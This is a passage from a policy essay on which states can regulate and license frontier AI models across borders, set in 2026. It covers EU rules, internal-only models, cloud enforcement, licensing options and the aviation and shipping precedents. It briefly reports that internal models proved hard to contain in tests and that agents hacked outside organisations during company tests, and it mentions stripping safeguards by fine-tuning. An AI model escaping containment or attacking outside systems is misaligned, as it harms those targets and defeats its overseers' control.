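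The EU's training rules may spread abroad partly because a second training run is expensive, but separate safeguards cost much less. A company can use different classifiers with the same weights for customers in different countries, much as Anthropic gave Fable and Mythos different safeguards. A developer may still keep its safeguards on worldwide because it fears lawsuits or scandal, but the cost of maintaining two versions won't force it to.

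When a model's weights are published, Germany doesn't even have a company to persuade. Somebody abroad can download the model, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning and use it against German targets. Germany can prosecute the attacker if it ever gains custody of them, but it already had that power before there were any AI rules.

### Models that stay inside

A model with no customers may be the hardest for the country of use to regulate. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these stronger models were hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

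If the companies withheld their most capable models, market rules would cover the weaker models and miss the most dangerous ones. The employees were worried about safety rather than regulation, but strict conditions on release could also lead companies to withhold models. A developer that finds a model too expensive to get approved in Europe can still use it to write code or train its successors, and sell the results.

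Keeping a model internal also doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic told Axios. Thieves can steal the weights. The agents that hacked outside organisations during the summer were running in the companies' own tests, so no restriction on European customers would have stopped them. California can demand a summary of the risks because the companies are there. The Commission would instead have to rely on the example of internal use in its guidelines, or show that the duties for a later, released model already applied.

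### Leverage over the company

Supporters of market rules can reply that a regulator doesn't need to reach the model if it can put enough pressure on the company. If the Delaware company earned €4 billion a year in the EU and European safety rules would cost it €100 million, it would have an obvious reason to comply, even with rules about what it does in Virginia. The EU could also write a broader rule than the present one and let a company sell any of its models in Europe only if it secured all of them, including those it keeps to itself. The company would then risk its European sales if it left an internal model unprotected.

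This is probably the best available answer to the problem of internal models, though it has political limits. European businesses and hospitals would also suffer if the company left. The long negotiation over Mythos showed that the EU needs things from developers too. The American government may take the company's side. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a competition law for large platforms. The United States might resist harder if the EU demanded access to a secret model that American agencies were using.

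Assets in the EU make a fine much easier to collect. National courts enforce the Commission's fines through their ordinary procedures, against the same European assets that the injured employee could claim. Clearview had no such assets. A frontier developer with thousands of European customers is easier to collect from than Clearview, but a small laboratory that gives its weights away could be just as hard to collect from.

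Regulators could also enforce rules through cloud companies, especially for open-weight models. Because large models need so many chips, many businesses rent a copy from a cloud provider instead of running their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have large data centres in Europe. If the law allowed it, a regulator could order them to stop running a particular model for European customers, even if its developer in another country ignored the regulator. This would do little about smaller models that fit on a single computer, or about companies with their own chips.

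Such an order also wouldn't stop a criminal from renting the same model from a provider outside Europe. The worldwide switch-off of June 2026 worked because the two models' weights were unpublished and their developer was in the United States.

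## Which state should license a model present in several

In June 2026, one government's order decided whether anybody in the world could use Fable 5. People in Canada and Germany lost the service, but their governments had no say. If governments want to require advance approval for powerful models, they have to agree on which government gives it or let each decide for itself.

### Two kinds of licence

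A **public licence** is a state's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as training a model, holding its weights, publishing them or offering the model to customers. The export licences that the United States briefly required for Fable were a narrow example. The EU AI Act and the laws in California and New York don't require licences.

A **private licence** is the developer's permission to use downloaded weights, like the one Moonshot AI attaches to Kimi K3. The developer can waive its terms for anyone. If Brazil licensed models, a firm in São Paulo that wanted to sell access to Kimi K3 might need both Moonshot's permission and a Brazilian licence, because neither would replace the other.

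*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any public licence for model weights, because American courts might treat weights as speech.

### Four possible licensors

| Licensor | What it can inspect | What it can stop | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home state (the United States) | The company's records, staff and internal models | Whatever the company does, anywhere | Move its headquarters, or leave the work to an independent foreign company |
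| State of training (the United States, Norway) | The building, the chips and the run in progress | The part of the run on its territory | Train elsewhere |
| State hosting the weights (the United States, Ireland, Singapore) | The local copy, if it has the key | Storage and inference there | Move the copy in about a quarter of an hour |
| State where the company offers the model (Brazil, Germany) | The model's answers, and whatever the company agrees to show | Local sales | Withhold the model, or publish the weights and let users fetch them |

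The home state has the widest reach. It can license a model that never leaves the company, and moving a headquarters is much harder than moving a file. It is also the state most likely to regulate the company leniently, because it collects the company's taxes and may use the model in its armed forces.

Only the state where a model is trained can act within its own territory before the finished weights exist. That state can approve the training plan and monitor the run, but at that stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so someone else may have to judge the finished model.

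A state that hosts a copy of the weights is poorly placed to judge the model. If the Delaware company kept copies in thirty countries, thirty regulators would test the same file. It makes more sense for Singapore to license the data centre's security and leave the model to other states. The state where the company offers the model has the best reason to care about local customers, but it depends on the company for most of its information.

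### When two licensors disagree

Suppose the United States licenses the Delaware company's model and Germany refuses because German testers think it helps too much with cyberattacks. If the company hosts the model, it can obey both governments by turning away German customers, because the American licence permits it to sell the model but doesn't oblige it to sell in Germany.

A country's refusal to license a hosted model takes effect within that country, but a single home state that allows a model's weights to be published can defeat every other country's refusal. Every country bears the risk of publication, which is a reason to require several states to agree to it. However, giving nearly 200 states a veto would in practice ban powerful open-weight models.

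Suppose Norway halts the training run halfway because of alarming test results, but the United States sees no problem. If the company already has a recent backup in Texas, it can continue training there, and Norway will have lost a customer without stopping the model.

The hardest conflict would arise if Germany demanded access to the model before licensing it and American law forbade the company from giving a foreign government that access. The company would then have to give up its German customers to obey both countries' laws.

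### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments, companies and outside experts agree on minimum safety standards for powerful civilian models.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
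3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the rules and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and can refuse to send them AI chips.

A stronger version would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with a failing state would risk losing its own certificate. International punishment usually fails because every government hopes another will bear the cost, but under this version governments would have to organise to avoid punishing. Trager and colleagues concede that it would be harder to launch and that a few large markets could make it collapse by leaving.

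They sketch three public licences that a certified country might require. One would cover developing and deploying a model above, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, another would cover AI companies that train with a lot of computation, and the last would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A centre at that limit with Nvidia H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could reach the model threshold in a month:

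10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The Delaware company would need a licence for its model, which used twenty times that much computation. But running a copy takes only about 16 chips, so a small server room in Singapore wouldn't need a data centre licence.

The proposal doesn't fully settle which state should license the model. The home state would supervise the company, and the state with the chips would license the data centre. Imports would depend on whether the AI was trained in a certified country. If Norway lost its certificate, Germany would have to refuse the Delaware company's model even if the United States had approved it. Germany might also have to refuse the Brazilian firm's report, if it could find out which model had written it. The proposal has no rule for deciding between Norway and the United States if both hold certificates but disagree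 about the training run.

An alternative is to certify the AI system and have other countries accept the certificate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends extending to AI the international networks that already vouch for auditors in other industries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades states' cross-border cooperation partly on whether they recognize foreign certification. Accepting foreign certificates would keep a careful company from being penalized for its government's failings. However, a buyer can't tell from a system's certificate whether any government could stop the company if the system later proved dangerous.

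### Aircraft and ships

Aviation has a rule for deciding which state is responsible for an aircraft, and AI lacks one for models. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft can't be validly registered in more than one state at a time. The state of registry certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly, and other states accept the certificate if the standards behind it meet the international minimum. A later amendment, Article 83 *bis*, lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties by agreement. Ireland, where many leasing companies register aircraft, can hand supervision to the country whose airline flies them. States could similarly agree that each model has one lead licensor, ordinarily the developer's home state, and let it delegate inspections to other states. For example, Norway could inspect a training run that takes place there.

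The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' oversight and publishes the results, but it leaves grounding airlines to individual countries because it has no power to do so itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of foreign regulators. After it downgraded Mexico's regulator in 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add US routes until 2023, however safe their own aircraft were.

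Accepting another country's certificate also spreads that country's mistakes. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and much of the world relied on its judgement. After a second crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The United States let it fly again in November 2020 and Europe in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. If AI had a lead licensor, other states would similarly need to be free to refuse a model they had first accepted.

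Shipping shows the risk of letting owners choose which state licenses them. Many shipowners choose a **flag of convenience**, such as Liberia's or Panama's, for lower taxes and lighter rules. Those two countries and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. In the *Saiga* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states can't challenge a registration just because there is no "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state. If a licence from any state were enough for a model, some country would probably sell licences with lax requirements.

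Governments dealt with lax ship registries mainly by inspecting ships in port. In 1978 a Liberian-registered tanker, the *Amoco Cadiz*, spilled its oil off Brittany, and in 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship, and the authorities publish white, grey and black lists of flags. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, so an open registry needn't be lax if other countries inspect its ships. The country where a company offers a hosted model can similarly refuse to admit it. But unlike a detained ship, which can't sail elsewhere, a model that Germany refuses can keep serving users in Brazil.

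These precedents are encouraging, but it is hard to say how much certification improved safety. Trager and colleagues report 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. Better engines, radar and navigation must account for much of the improvement.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and poorer countries

A country that faces a ban on its AI exports and a shortage of chips isn't fully free to reject the standards. Trager and colleagues reply that the standards would set a minimum, mostly for threats to public safety, and that each country would choose how to meet them. They also argue that world trade law allows restrictions for safety and national security, though it is less settled whether these can depend on how a product was made. Their answer is reasonable for rules on bioweapons, where most governments agree, but it doesn't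 deal with unequal power. European hospitals and businesses depend on American models, so a body that refused to certify the United States would be asking the EU to do itself serious harm.

Verification is difficult because the organisation would inspect regulators and largely take their word about companies. Trager and colleagues chose this design because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory could learn how to build the model and take that knowledge home. The national regulator would serve as a "firewall", and a government could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it. But a regulator could also protect its own country's developer without anyone outside noticing. An international register of AI chips, which they also suggest, would help show where large training runs are possible, but not whether anybody tested the resulting models honestly.

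Poorer countries may lack the staff to supervise AI companies. Trager and colleagues propose letting these countries ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, while national governments would remain responsible for penalties. There is a precedent in Kyrgyzstan, where the aviation agency and experts from four countries helped to fix safety problems after a 2016 audit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also describes such help as a way to keep countries with weak regulation from losing access to powerful AI.

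Even with help to comply, a poor country with no AI laboratories could lose chips and investment because its regulator was too small. The proposal is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when the task force put it on its "grey list". A poor country might also have little influence over the AI rules, since Trager and colleagues suggest giving a greater say to the countries with the most advanced AI industries.

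### China, the United States and Britain

China comes closest to a public licence. Under its Interim Measures, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, a developer can't launch it to the public until the internet regulator accepts the registration. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Technical guidance from that year required acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of sampled test questions, many of them about forbidden political content. Under the same guidance, companies building on someone else's model were to choose a registered one, so a Shanghai company couldn't just download the Delaware company's weights and launch a chatbot.

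Under China's measures, the state where a company offers a service licenses it. China claims authority over services offered to its own public and doesn't say who should license a model elsewhere. The measures have no procedure for accepting another country's approval.

The United States has a voluntary review of powerful AI models under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises mandatory licensing. By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models and the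 White House was urging Meta to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

Calling the review voluntary is a little misleading. HSF Kramer describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

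The review also shows the weaknesses of licensing by the home state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

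The order doesn't mention other countries' authority over the same models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the conflict between American and German licensors could become real, and the United States would have taken the lead without any agreement.

Britain wants an agreement but hasn't proposed a division of authority. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, announces that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It has four aims:

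- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The announcement doesn't say which country's experts would check a model trained in Texas and Norway, or whether other governments would have to accept their findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that can't test models themselves, if the testers get access.
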